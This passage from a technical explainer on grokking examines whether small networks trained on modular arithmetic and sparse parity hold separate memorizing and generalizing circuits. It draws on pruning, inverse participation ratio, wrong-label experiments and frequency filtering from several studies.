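Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already encoded while memorizing. His experiment supports the weaker claim that the right frequencies and phases can be read from the weights at that stage. He rebuilt the network with every neuron's wave at the same strength, which can amplify a pattern that had almost no influence on the original network's output. When he kept the strengths and offsets from the trained weights, accuracy was significantly lower. The training answers also follow the rule, so weights that only store those answers may carry some trace of it. Networks trained on entirely random answers would have been a more demanding comparison than random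 weights.

### Sparse parity and the pruning test

Frequencies are useful only for tasks built on waves. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for two circuits in the neurons themselves, using a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 bits, written as +1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of them:

$$y = x_i\,x_j\,x_k.$$

The positions i, j and k are the same for every example, but the input doesn't mark them. The other 37 bits are irrelevant. The answer is −1 if an odd number of the three relevant bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. Knowing only two of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, since the third can always flip it.

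Merrill and colleagues trained five networks, each with a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, using different random starting points and training sets. Each training set had 1,000 random examples out of about a trillion possible strings, which is more than enough to determine the rule. There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, and each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so around 20 examples would usually be enough to find the rule by checking every choice. But the networks first fitted the training examples while they did no better than chance on the test set, and only later jumped to perfect test accuracy.

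The pruning test measures how many neurons a network needs to produce its current predictions. It removes neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first. The active subnetwork is the smallest remaining group of neurons that still gives the same answer as the full network on every input in a chosen set.

This group was large while the networks were memorizing, and it shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy rose. By the end of training, only 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of the 1,000 neurons were left in it across the five runs. The group's size can be computed from the training examples alone, so its shrinkage marks the transition without test data.

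Eight neurons is a natural size for this task because three bits have eight possible combinations, and a network can compute the answer with one neuron to detect each. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version with six neurons. They speculate that their networks use variants of these two designs, but they didn't confirm this by reading the weights. Four neurons would be enough, so training did not find the smallest possible network.

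The team then traced the 6 or 8 neurons of the final subnetwork back through training and compared them with the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. All three groups had similar average norms until shortly before grokking, when the norm of the final subnetwork grew rapidly and most of the other neurons decayed toward zero. The neurons that dominated during memorization grew slightly and then decayed.

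The neurons' influence on the output changed too. Merrill and colleagues ran the small group and the rest of the network separately, and counted how often each gave the same test predictions as the whole network. At the transition, the small group came to match the whole network on every prediction, while the rest matched it less often. The results were similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant bits instead of three.

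Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth in norm probably causes the small group to take over. Their measurements show only that the two happen together, because they didn't block the growth to see whether the network would still generalize.

### Separate neurons or shared ones?

Merrill and colleagues describe the two subnetworks as largely distinct. This is partly guaranteed by their procedure, which divides the neurons into a final subnetwork and everything else, so the two groups can't overlap. But the division also separates the behaviors, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. The final neurons are mostly inactive during memorization, and the neurons that are active then fade away later. For sparse parity, in a network with far more neurons than the rule needs, this is fairly good evidence that the two circuits use mostly different neurons.

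The evidence from modular addition is different because restricted and excluded loss divide the logits after the network has computed them. Any table of logits can be split into key frequencies and a remainder. The split is informative here because, for a long stretch of training, the key frequencies get better at predicting unseen pairs while the remainder still helps on training pairs. This shows that there are two contributions to the output, but not that each has its own weights.

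The two circuits probably overlap in these networks. All but 79 of the finished transformer's neurons closely follow a single frequency, so few could have stayed outside the generalizing circuit. Nanda and Lieberum suspect that most of the memorization also happens in the layer containing these neurons. That layer's weights grow larger than those of other parts during the first thousand steps and return to a similar size by about step 3,000. If Nanda and Lieberum are right, many of the neurons that ended up computing waves had earlier helped to store answers.

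*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks individual neurons in networks with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on three quarters of the addition table modulo 23. During memorization, all the frequencies in a neuron's weights grow, although at different speeds. Later, the strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The same row of weights therefore contains both the frequency that will belong to the generalizing circuit and the others, which help to fit the training pairs.

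This sharing also limits what a researcher can conclude from removing a neuron. If test accuracy drops, the neuron mattered to the generalizing circuit, but it may also have been part of the memorizing circuit.

### What is known about the memorizing circuit

Researchers usually identify the memorizing circuit by elimination. In modular addition, it is whatever still fits the training pairs after they remove the key frequencies. In sparse parity, it is the large group of neurons that controls the output before a smaller group does. The remainder can also include other things, such as errors in the generalizing circuit. For instance, the fitted sum of five cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the transformer's logits unexplained, and nothing shows that stored answers account for all of it.

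The remainder is sometimes more than a plain lookup table. Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition and division, two of the tasks Power and colleagues had used, with three runs of each. Before grokking, test accuracy was close to zero on division but clearly above chance on addition. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the network exploited symmetry, since the order of the inputs matters in division but not in addition. They calculated how many test pairs a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result, and the plateau on addition matched that figure. The same symmetry probably also raised the plateau in Manir and Rupa's run.

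They present this as a hypothesis based on the match between two numbers, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. It means that the early network in this experiment had learned one regularity of addition, though it had not learned to add, which is why they describe it as "not exactly memorizing".

Whether a network learns this symmetry seems to depend on how it receives its inputs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the network sums the two embeddings first, as Manir and Rupa's does, so the symmetry is built in. As expected, it gets the reversed training pairs right during memorization and fails on all other unseen pairs. Swaroop's networks have separate weights for each input. Reversed training pairs should have made up roughly 30% of their unseen pairs, yet test accuracy was 0% when the networks had just fitted the training set, so they were not using the symmetry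 at that point.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also describes what memorization looks like in the weights more directly than the other studies do. It describes memorization as a perturbed Fourier solution, in which each neuron contains many waves of different strengths. Together the waves fit the training pairs, but they aren't clean enough to work on other pairs. On this account, the memorizing circuit is made of waves, as the generalizing one is. The description is too general to explain how a particular mixture of waves produces the right answer for 5 + 9 and a wrong one for an unseen pair such as 6 + 9.

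The same networks first memorized the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders. While they did so, their accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and they fitted those pairs only later. The networks' design keeps them from distinguishing the two orders, so a pair that appears in both counts twice in the training loss. This probably explains why they memorized those pairs first.

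Nanda and Lieberum write that they don't understand how their transformer memorizes. They list the memorizing circuit as a problem for future work and suggest studying it in networks trained on random answers, where there is no rule to find. In a comment under their post, Nanda guesses that the network fits a single irregular curve to all the examples at once rather than storing them one at a time, but he had not tested the idea.

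## What happens when some training labels are wrong?

A network gives the same answer to a training pair whether it memorizes the label or computes the sum, unless the label is wrong. Suppose the task is addition modulo 97 and the training set contains the example 5 + 9 = 40. A network that answers 40 must have memorized the example, because addition gives 14. If a network reproduces many such labels and also gets unseen pairs right, it must contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

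Darshil Doshi and colleagues ran this test in *To grok or not to grok* (2023), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They used a two-layer network with 500 squaring neurons, the design for which Gromov had found an explicit periodic solution. They trained it on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs. They replaced the labels of 35% of these pairs, about 1,650, with random numbers from 0 to 96, so about 17 would be correct by chance. All the test labels were correct.

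The training loss was the mean squared error between the logits and their targets, which were 1 for the labeled answer and 0 for the other 96.

The network had separate weights for the two inputs, which it needed for this test. As Liu and Lu point out, a network that ignores the order of the inputs cannot fit random labels that differ between 3 + 8 and 8 + 3.

Without weight decay, training accuracy and test accuracy both ended close to 100%. The network had stored the wrong labels and could still add. This proves that the two circuits can exist together in one trained network, but not that they do after training on clean labels, because a network can fit wrong labels only by memorizing them but can also fit clean labels by using the rule.

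### Six outcomes

Doshi and colleagues then varied the share of the table used for training from 10 to 90%, the share of wrong labels from 0 to 90%, and the strength of regularization. Regularization is any change to training, such as weight decay, that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers sorted the trained networks into six phases by accuracy. The thresholds below are for 35% wrong labels, and training accuracy is the share of training examples where the network's answer matches the given label, even if that label is wrong.

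| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | Reproduces the wrong labels and adds correctly elsewhere |
| Partial inversion | 70% to 90% | at least 90% | Reproduces some wrong labels and gives the true sum for the others |
| Full inversion | below 70% | at least 90% | Gives the true sum everywhere, even on pairs with wrong labels |
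| Memorization | at least 90% | below 90% | Reproduces the training labels but does not generalize |
| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | Generalizes at first, then loses the ability |
| Confusion | below 90% | below 90% | Never does well on either set |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. In full inversion, the network answers every training pair by the rule, so it matches the 65% of labels that the team left alone, plus the few random labels that happen to be right (35% divided by 97, or 0.4%). Training accuracy is therefore about 65%, even though the network gets every sum right. Test accuracy is close to 100% because the test labels follow the rule.

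The 70% boundary changes with the noise. It is 105% minus the percentage of wrong labels, which leaves some room for chance matches. When fewer than 15% of the labels are wrong, the thresholds for coexistence and full inversion overlap, so the classification is informative only at higher noise levels.

When the network was trained on half the table with 35% of the labels wrong, changing only the weight decay moved it through four of the phases. A weight decay of 0 gave coexistence, 5 gave partial inversion, 15 gave full inversion and 20 gave forgetting. These are large values. At this experiment's learning rate, a weight decay of 15 shrinks every weight by 15% at each step.

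The logits on wrongly labeled pairs show the two circuits competing on a single input. In the examples that Doshi and colleagues plot, the wrong label and the true sum have much larger logits than the other answers. The wrong label's logit is higher than the true sum's in coexistence, about equal to it in partial inversion, and much lower in full inversion.

More training data also favored the rule, because it includes more correct examples. With plenty of data, partial inversion occurred even without explicit regularization. With very little data or very many wrong labels, the network only memorized.

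When regularization was strong enough for full inversion, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on the training and test sets. Later, training accuracy suddenly dropped from 100% to about 65% as the network lost the wrong answers it had memorized, though it could still add. If all the labels had been correct, training accuracy would have stayed at 100%, and the accuracy curve would not have shown the loss of memorized answers.

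### Measuring how periodic a neuron is

To find where the network stores the wrong labels, Doshi and colleagues needed to tell generalizing neurons from memorizing ones. Each neuron in Gromov's solution has a single frequency, so they used the inverse participation ratio (IPR) to measure how concentrated each neuron's weights are on a few frequencies. The IPR comes from physics, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* had already applied it to networks of this kind.

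Take one row of a neuron's weights, such as its weights for the 97 possible values of a, and let $s_k$ be the strength of frequency k in that row. Then

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k s_k^4}{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}.$$

If the row is a pure wave with strength 3, the IPR is 3⁴/(3²)² = 81/81 = 1. If the row is spread evenly over all 48 frequencies with strength 1 each, the IPR is 48/48², or about 0.02. Some other cases help in reading the scale:

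| Row of weights | IPR |
|---|---|
| One frequency only | 1 |
| One frequency with 90% of the power, the rest spread evenly | 0.81 |
| Two equally strong frequencies | 0.5 |
| Random numbers | about 0.04 |
| All 48 frequencies equally strong | 0.02 |

A neuron's IPR is the average over its three rows of weights, one each for a, b and the candidate answers. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the IPR, so the IPR measures the shape of the rows, not the neuron's influence on the output.

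IPR values also depend on how a paper counts frequencies. The values above count each frequency once, which agrees with the IPR of 1 that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives for the explicit solution. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, use a Fourier transform that lists every frequency twice, which gives a pure wave an IPR of 0.5 and unstructured weights an IPR of about 0.02 to 0.03.

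In the coexistence phase, the IPRs of the 500 neurons formed two peaks, one at high values and one at low values. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the high-IPR neurons carry out addition and the low-IPR neurons store the wrong labels. The distribution shifted toward higher values in partial inversion, and the low-IPR neurons almost disappeared in full inversion.

The histograms fit this proposal but cannot confirm it, because periodic weights can appear without generalization. When Mehendale and Chopra trained five two-layer networks on shuffled labels, which leave no rule to learn, the average IPR rose clearly above its starting level in all five. It also rose in all seven of their transformer runs that memorized without ever generalizing. Finding out what the two groups of neurons do requires removing them.

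### Removing neurons from either end

Doshi and colleagues took a trained network from the coexistence phase and removed its neurons one at a time, without further training. After each removal, they measured accuracy on the test pairs, on the correctly labeled training pairs and on the wrongly labeled ones.

Pruning neurons from lowest to highest IPR gradually stopped the network from reproducing the wrong labels. Its accuracy on test pairs and correctly labeled training pairs stayed high, and overall training accuracy settled near 65%. Pruning therefore turned a coexistence network into one that behaved like a network in full inversion.

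Starting with the highest IPR had the opposite effect, lowering test accuracy while the network went on reproducing the wrong labels. Accuracy on the correctly labeled training pairs also fell, and sooner than accuracy on the wrongly labeled ones. The low-IPR neurons therefore seem to have stored the wrongly labeled pairs more firmly than the correctly labeled ones, probably because the periodic neurons already supplied the right answers for the correctly labeled pairs.

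Together, the two experiments are much stronger evidence than either would be alone. After the high-IPR neurons were removed, the network still reproduced the wrong labels but could no longer add, so the wrong labels are not simply fragile and lost first under any damage. Removing only the low-IPR neurons could not have shown this.

The team repeated the experiment in the other phases. In partial inversion, removing high-IPR neurons made the network reproduce more of the wrong labels. It had evidently stored some of these labels, but the periodic neurons had outweighed them in its answers. In full inversion, the same procedure raised accuracy on the wrong labels only slightly, and only near the end, because few low-IPR neurons were left.

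Wider networks could lose more of their neurons and still generalize. Doshi and colleagues pruned networks with 500 to 10,000 neurons, removing the neurons with the lowest IPR first, and counted how many neurons each network needed to keep generalizing. This number grew more slowly than the width.

They describe the two groups of neurons as distinct and independent sub-networks, but their loss measurements suggest that the groups' functions overlap somewhat. Gromov's solution produces unwanted terms that have to cancel, and the low-IPR neurons help cancel them when there is little or no weight decay. Removing these neurons therefore both lowers the test loss, by removing memorized answers, and raises it, by leaving more of the unwanted terms. Test accuracy hardly changes, because the unwanted terms are rarely large enough to change which answer has the largest logit.

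### Weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm

Three regularizers produced full inversion in the two-layer network, but they did not all do it in the same way.

With more weight decay, fewer neurons had a low IPR, more had a high IPR, and the network needed less data to generalize. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favors the generalizing circuit because that circuit is more efficient. Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay converts memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Their histograms compare separately trained networks, so they show that the proportions change but do not track individual neurons.

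Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, led to a similar shift in IPR, probably because the neurons that perform addition are redundant. With 500 neurons and 48 frequencies, about ten neurons can share each frequency, and addition still works if a few of them are missing. A stored label that depends on a particular combination of neurons is easier to disrupt. Too much dropout caused confusion because it effectively narrows the network. At a dropout probability of 0.9, for example, only about 50 of the 500 neurons are active at a time, and the network can neither learn the rule nor store all the labels.

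BatchNorm rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread over a batch of training examples, then multiplies it by a factor that the network learns. Doshi and colleagues tested it in networks trained on 65% of the table, with 20% wrong labels and batches of 64 pairs. Networks with and without BatchNorm had similar IPR distributions, and the low-IPR neurons were still present in full inversion. But the learned factors were strongly correlated with IPR. They were large for periodic neurons and small for the others, which reduced the output of the neurons that could store wrong labels.

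Part of this result comes from the small batches rather than BatchNorm. Smaller random batches make each update noisier, and they led to more inversion even without an explicit regularizer. Inversion was even stronger with BatchNorm. LayerNorm, a related method that rescales across the neurons for one input at a time, also helped, but the team found no similar link between its factors and IPR.

So a researcher can infer little from full inversion about what remains in the weights. Weight decay and dropout leave almost no low-IPR neurons, but with BatchNorm these neurons remain and have lost influence.

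### When weight decay is too strong

At a weight decay of 20, the network first behaved as in full inversion. Test accuracy reached 100%, and training accuracy leveled off near 65%. Then both accuracies fell to chance because the weights kept shrinking toward zero.

Doshi and colleagues give a rough explanation based on the squaring neurons. The output multiplies a squared sum of input weights by an output weight, so halving all the weights divides the output by eight. The updates that should restore the weights also depend on products of weights, so they shrink faster than the weights do. Weight decay removes the same percentage of each weight at every step, so once the weights are small enough, it can shrink them faster than the updates restore them.

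The collapse occurred only in grokked networks that used activations such as squaring and were trained with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. It did not occur with ReLU neurons or with cross-entropy loss. The team regards the explanation as heuristic and leaves a fuller account to later work. The collapse means that more weight decay doesn't always favor the generalizing circuit over the memorizing one. In this setup, a weight decay of 15 removed only the memorized labels, while 20 eventually destroyed the rule as well.

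### Transformers and deeper networks

In one-layer transformers and in ReLU networks with three layers of weights, more weight decay again favored generalization over memorization, and the input weights became more periodic. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the first layer encodes numbers as waves in any network that generalizes on this task, while the later layers may combine the waves in different ways. Changing the transformer's depth did not affect the IPR distribution, but adding attention heads shifted it toward higher values.

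Dropout and BatchNorm were much less useful in transformers and three-layer networks, where only weight decay produced full inversion. In transformers, a small amount of dropout still allowed coexistence, but probabilities above 0.1 did not help. Three-layer networks often failed to memorize their training data with a dropout probability of only 0.05, and the team could not fully explain why. BatchNorm produced only coexistence in the three-layer networks. Its factors again followed IPR near the output but not at the input, where neurons with very low IPR remained.

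With cross-entropy loss, the two-layer network needed much more regularization than with mean squared error, and inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay. For multiplication modulo 97, the phases were almost the same as for addition. The team also found full inversion in a four-layer network trained with wrong labels and weight decay on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They could not identify the generalizing neurons in that network because nobody had an explicit solution for recognizing digits.

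Later work with ReLU neurons suggests that the two groups are less clearly separated. Swaroop found that as the share of wrong labels rose, test accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve and fewer neurons had clearly periodic weights. The neurons that stayed periodic still satisfied Gromov's phase condition almost perfectly at every noise level. Liu and Lu trained networks with up to 80% wrong labels and found that the rule was still present in the weights. Removing low-IPR neurons recovered only part of it, which suggests that many neurons contribute to both circuits.

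### The rule or the exceptions first?

Wrong labels also let researchers see what a network learns first. Liu and Lu found that at the very start of training, their networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. They attribute this to the wrongly labeled examples, which produce larger updates when the network trains on all examples at once. The same order appeared on MNIST.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, saw a different order in small transformers trained from scratch. One task was adding four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training examples had wrong sums. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the true one, so a network could not get part of it by adding correctly. By step 4,000, the network gave the true answer even for nearly all the wrongly labeled examples, although it had never seen those answers. After about step 5,000, it began to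 reproduce the wrong sums. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still got unseen sums right.

The smaller share of wrong labels probably doesn't explain the difference, because Liu and Lu found that networks fit wrong labels sooner than correct ones, and by a wider margin when fewer labels were wrong. The two studies also measured different things. Liu and Lu compared how soon a network fits wrong and correct training labels, and early in training it may be storing both. Du and colleagues compared stored answers with computed ones. In their study, the network learned the rule before the exceptions, which is the reverse of the order in grokking, and they do not claim that this order holds in general.

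### Stored answers that depend on computed ones

Du and colleagues also found that the network still computes the true sum on wrongly labeled examples, then replaces it with the stored wrong answer at the end. They applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, which gives a rough reading of the answer at each stage. On these examples, the third of the four layers gave the true first digit about 50% of the time and the stored wrong digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

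The second task tested whether the stored answers depend on this computation. The networks learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Again, some training answers were wrong. A network has to work out the intermediate person (here, Drew) to answer an unseen question, but it could in principle reproduce a stored wrong answer directly from the question.

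Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person from individual layers. This hurt the answers to unseen questions most, but it also made the stored wrong answers substantially less likely. They also traced which connections mattered for each kind of answer. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the connections for unseen questions appeared to be a subset of those for stored answers. In these transformers, the memorizing circuit relied partly on the generalizing one, so damage to the generalizing circuit would also damage memorization. Doshi's two-layer network, by contrast, kept reproducing the wrong labels after it lost the ability to add.

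## Can the generalizing circuit be separated out after training?

Pruning neurons by IPR took most of the memorized labels out of the two-layer network in *To grok or not to grok*. In the transformers that Du and colleagues studied, however, damage to the computed answers also weakened the stored ones. Whether researchers can take a trained network apart depends partly on what they count as a separation. It can mean three things:

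- Separation by neuron assigns each neuron to one circuit or the other, as pruning by IPR does.
- Separation by frequency keeps all the neurons but splits the weights inside each one, so that one wave goes to the generalizing circuit and the rest to the memorizing circuit. On tasks without waves, the split could follow some other pattern, or direction, in the weights.
- Separation by function requires that each circuit can do its job without the other, wherever the two are located.

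A network can allow one of these and not the others.

### One neuron with two jobs

Suppose a network has learned addition modulo 113 and must also store the wrong label 5 + 9 = 40. Each of three training pairs activates two of the same three neurons with strength 1. Training then changes one output weight per neuron, adding 1 to the weights from neurons 1 and 2 to answer 40 and subtracting 1 from the weight from neuron 3 to that answer.

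| Pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Change in the logit for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 20 + 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 64 + 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Only 5 + 9 is affected. The network has stored a label without setting aside a neuron for it. With a real network, there are far more pairs than neurons, so the cancellation would be approximate and would require small changes in many neurons.

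Each neuron's output weights are now a wave plus a single spike at 40. If the wave has strength 1, their IPR is still about 0.97, so the neuron looks almost perfectly periodic. Removing it would damage both the addition and the stored label.

Splitting by frequency works much better. A spike contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so keeping only the neuron's own frequency leaves just 2/113 of the spike's height at 40. The boost to the wrong label drops from 2 to about 0.04, and the wave hardly changes. But the same split can't isolate the stored label. That label depends on which neurons 5 + 9 activates, so if the input weights are pure waves, removing the waves destroys the label too.

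### Frequency filtering

Liu and Lu tried this kind of split on real networks. They trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 ReLU neurons on half of the addition table modulo 113, about 6,400 pairs. They gave a chosen share of these pairs labels drawn at random from the 112 wrong answers, and kept all the test labels correct. The networks trained for 200,000 passes through the data, with cross-entropy loss and a default weight decay of 0.1.

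Their method, frequency filtering, needs no further training:

1. For each neuron, find the strongest frequency in its weights for the candidate answers.
2. Keep that frequency in this row of weights and delete everything else.
3. Keep the same frequency in the neuron's weights for a and for b.
4. Build one network from all the waves that were kept and another from everything that was deleted. Both use the original network's output biases (constants added to the logits).

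Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the network built from the waves reached near-perfect test accuracy, much better than the original network. The network built from the deleted parts reproduced many of the wrong labels but got few test pairs right.

The correct labels are easier to find than one might expect when 80% of labels are wrong, because the right answer is still by far the most common label for every sum. Each possible sum has 113 pairs, and about 56 of them are in the training set. About 11 of those have the correct label, while the other 45 are scattered over 112 wrong answers.

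The filter also probably didn't create the rule by itself. It leaves each neuron with one wave per row, but waves add correctly only if their phases match, and the filter doesn't adjust phases. In Liu and Lu's networks, the phases already nearly met Gromov's condition, though less closely at higher noise. In networks with at least 513 neurons, every frequency was the strongest in at least one neuron. Wang and colleagues prove that such waves are enough for ReLU neurons in an idealized case. If all the waves are equally strong, the input phases are random and the output phases match them, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

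So the weights contained the rule, but other frequencies outweighed it in the logits. This is weak evidence about how much the original network relied on the rule for its answers.

Filtering also raised the test accuracy of networks trained on subtraction and of networks trained on clean labels, especially wide ones. Liu and Lu then tried a simpler version on a transformer trained with wrong labels, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights:

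| Accuracy on | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled training pairs | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wrongly labeled training pairs (matching the wrong label) | 100% | 36.8% |
| Test pairs | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The separation is much less complete here, since more than a third of the wrong labels remained. This may be partly because the filter is simpler, with one list of frequencies for the whole output layer instead of one frequency chosen for each neuron.

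### Changing the activation after training

A second check changes the trained networks' activation function and doesn't involve frequencies. Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with either squaring or a reversed ReLU, which outputs −x for negative inputs and zero for positive ones. Neither replacement lowered test accuracy, and with both, the networks reproduced fewer wrong labels.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains why addition survives the change. ReLU is the sum of two simple functions:

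$$\max(x, 0) = \tfrac12 |x| + \tfrac12 x.$$

The first term is even, so it is the same for x and −x. The second changes sign with x. When the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, the contributions of the second term cancel across the network, and the output comes from the absolute value. The paper tested this on a network trained on clean labels modulo 23. Accuracy stayed at 100% when |x|, x², x⁴ or the exponential function replaced ReLU. With x or x³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers.

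Reversed ReLU equals ½|x| − ½x, so it keeps ReLU's even term and flips the sign of the linear term. The loss of wrong labels therefore suggests that Liu and Lu's networks stored them partly using the linear term, which addition doesn't need. They describe this as storing noise in a non-symmetric way.

### Selecting whole neurons

Frequency filtering requires a researcher to know that waves matter. Liu and Lu also wanted a method for tasks whose rule is unknown, so they ranked neurons by a score they call neuron strength. For a neuron with input weights u and v, output weights w and activation φ, it is

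$$\text{strength} = \max_c |w(c)| \cdot \phi\Big(\max_a |u(a)| + \max_b |v(b)|\Big).$$

This is roughly the most the neuron could contribute to any logit. Unlike IPR, it depends on the size of the weights and not on their shape.

To find a generalizing group, they added neurons one after another, starting with the strongest, and kept the group with the highest accuracy on a validation set, a further 20% of the table with correct labels. To find a memorizing group, they started with the weakest neurons and added more until the group reproduced a set share of the wrong labels. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the rule, but choosing the generalizing group still requires reliable labels.

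In the addition networks, strong neurons also tended to have a high IPR, and the two scores worked about equally well. On modular multiplication, selecting neurons by strength brought a significant gain. Selecting them by IPR brought no noticeable gain, because multiplication has no simple waves when the numbers are in their usual order.

Selecting neurons improved test accuracy on addition, mostly when few labels were wrong, but by much less than filtering did. Liu and Lu then combined the methods by filtering only the neurons they had selected, but this was still clearly worse than filtering the whole network. The neurons they had discarded as weak must therefore have contained useful pieces of the rule, or at least waves that helped cancel unwanted terms.

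In wide networks, the generalizing and memorizing groups had no neurons in common. This shows only that one group is enough to reproduce the wrong labels and that a different group gives the best test accuracy. The separation may not be clean, because the generalizing group can still contain stored labels and the memorizing group can contain parts of the rule.

### Wrong labels come first

The overlap may be partly due to the order in which the networks learn. Liu and Lu found that their networks began to fit wrong labels slightly before correct ones, so the neurons may already store labels when their waves become dominant.

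Their explanation is that, early in training, the gradients from correctly and wrongly labeled pairs push the weights in partly opposite directions, but each training step still reduces the loss on both groups. When wrong labels are a minority, the reduction in their loss is divided among fewer examples, so the loss on each one falls faster. This fits the finding that the lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels.

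They also report the effect for MNIST, but the evidence is weak. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first pass through the data. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, as in the arithmetic tasks, a network that was wrong on 97.14% of the images would match 97.14/9, or 10.8%, of them by accident. The result with 20% wrong labels is just as close to chance. One pass later, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones, and 6% is again about the rate expected by chance. The arithmetic result doesn't have this problem because accidental matches are rare with 113 possible answers.

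### Why did the neurons separate more cleanly in 2023?

Doshi and colleagues had found two groups of neurons that they could remove almost independently. Their experiments differed from Liu and Lu's in at least four ways that could matter:

| | *To grok or not to grok* | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Squaring | Mostly ReLU |
| Loss | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Number of neurons | 500, with some runs up to 10,000 | 17 to 4,097 |
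| Wrong labels | 35% | Up to 80% |

Width is the least likely cause. The ranges overlap, and in Liu and Lu's experiments the two groups stopped sharing neurons as the networks got wider.

The activation function could matter, because a squaring neuron whose input is the sum of a wave and a residue outputs a term equal to twice their product, which disturbs the addition. An active ReLU neuron passes the sum through unchanged, so it can probably hold both with less interference. But Liu and Lu also trained squaring networks, and filtering raised their test accuracy above the level where it had stopped improving with width, so these networks also contained something to filter out.

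The loss function could matter too, since Doshi's networks retained wrong labels more persistently when trained with cross-entropy. But the team didn't repeat the pruning experiment with that loss, so its effect on the separation of neurons is unknown.

Noise level is the best-supported explanation for the difference in results. Liu and Lu found fewer periodic neurons and a smaller generalizing group when more labels were wrong, and selection helped less. Pruning also has a harder task at high noise. The 2023 network already answered nearly all test pairs correctly, so pruning only had to remove wrong labels without breaking the addition. At 80% noise, pruning has to restore test accuracy that the full network doesn't have. Pruning could therefore succeed in the first case and fail in the second even if the neurons were equally mixed in both. The two papers disagree less about the facts than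 their conclusions suggest, but measuring how much each factor contributes would require an experiment that changes the activation, loss and noise one at a time.

### What filtering leaves unresolved

One limit Liu and Lu point out is that their method requires knowing the form of the rule in advance. A researcher who didn't know that the rule for addition uses waves would have no reason to keep one frequency per neuron and delete the others.

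The other limit is that the outputs of the two filtered networks don't add up to the original network's output, even though their weights add up to its weights, because the activation acts on the sum of the two parts. Suppose the wave contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and the residue contributes −1. The original neuron outputs 1, but the separate neurons output 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Some of the original network's behavior therefore comes from the interaction between wave and residue. Filtering extracts a working generalizing circuit, but it doesn't divide the network into two complete circuits.

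Reading the answer from a hidden layer may avoid the need for a known rule. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly random labels, then built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a hidden layer's outputs. For each label, the probe summarizes the main directions in which those outputs vary across the training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the label whose directions best fit the layer's output for that image. The researchers built the probe with the same wrong labels they used to train the network.

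On MNIST with about 72% of the labels changed, the network got 34% of test images right and the probe got over 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a different network got about 25% right and the probe about 75%. Across eight network-dataset combinations and four noise levels, the probe on the best layer was more accurate than the network in every case but one.

These results show that the hidden layers still contain useful information about the true classes. They don't show that the network has a generalizing circuit, because such a circuit has to extend to the logits, and the probe replaces the last part of that path. The probe can also detect structure that the network didn't learn from its training labels. When Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a network on entirely random MNIST labels and then built the probe with the true labels, the probe reached 95% test accuracy.

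### Reusing the connections of a network that has generalized

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, asked whether part of a generalizing network can learn the task faster when it starts again. They worked with individual weights instead of whole neurons or frequencies. Their starting point was the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that can learn well by themselves. (The lottery ticket account of waves described earlier concerns frequencies competing within a neuron.)

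Researchers trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 67 until it generalized. They then dropped the smallest 60% of its weights and called the list of weights to keep a mask. They reset the remaining weights to their values from before training and trained this smaller network, which they call a grokked ticket.

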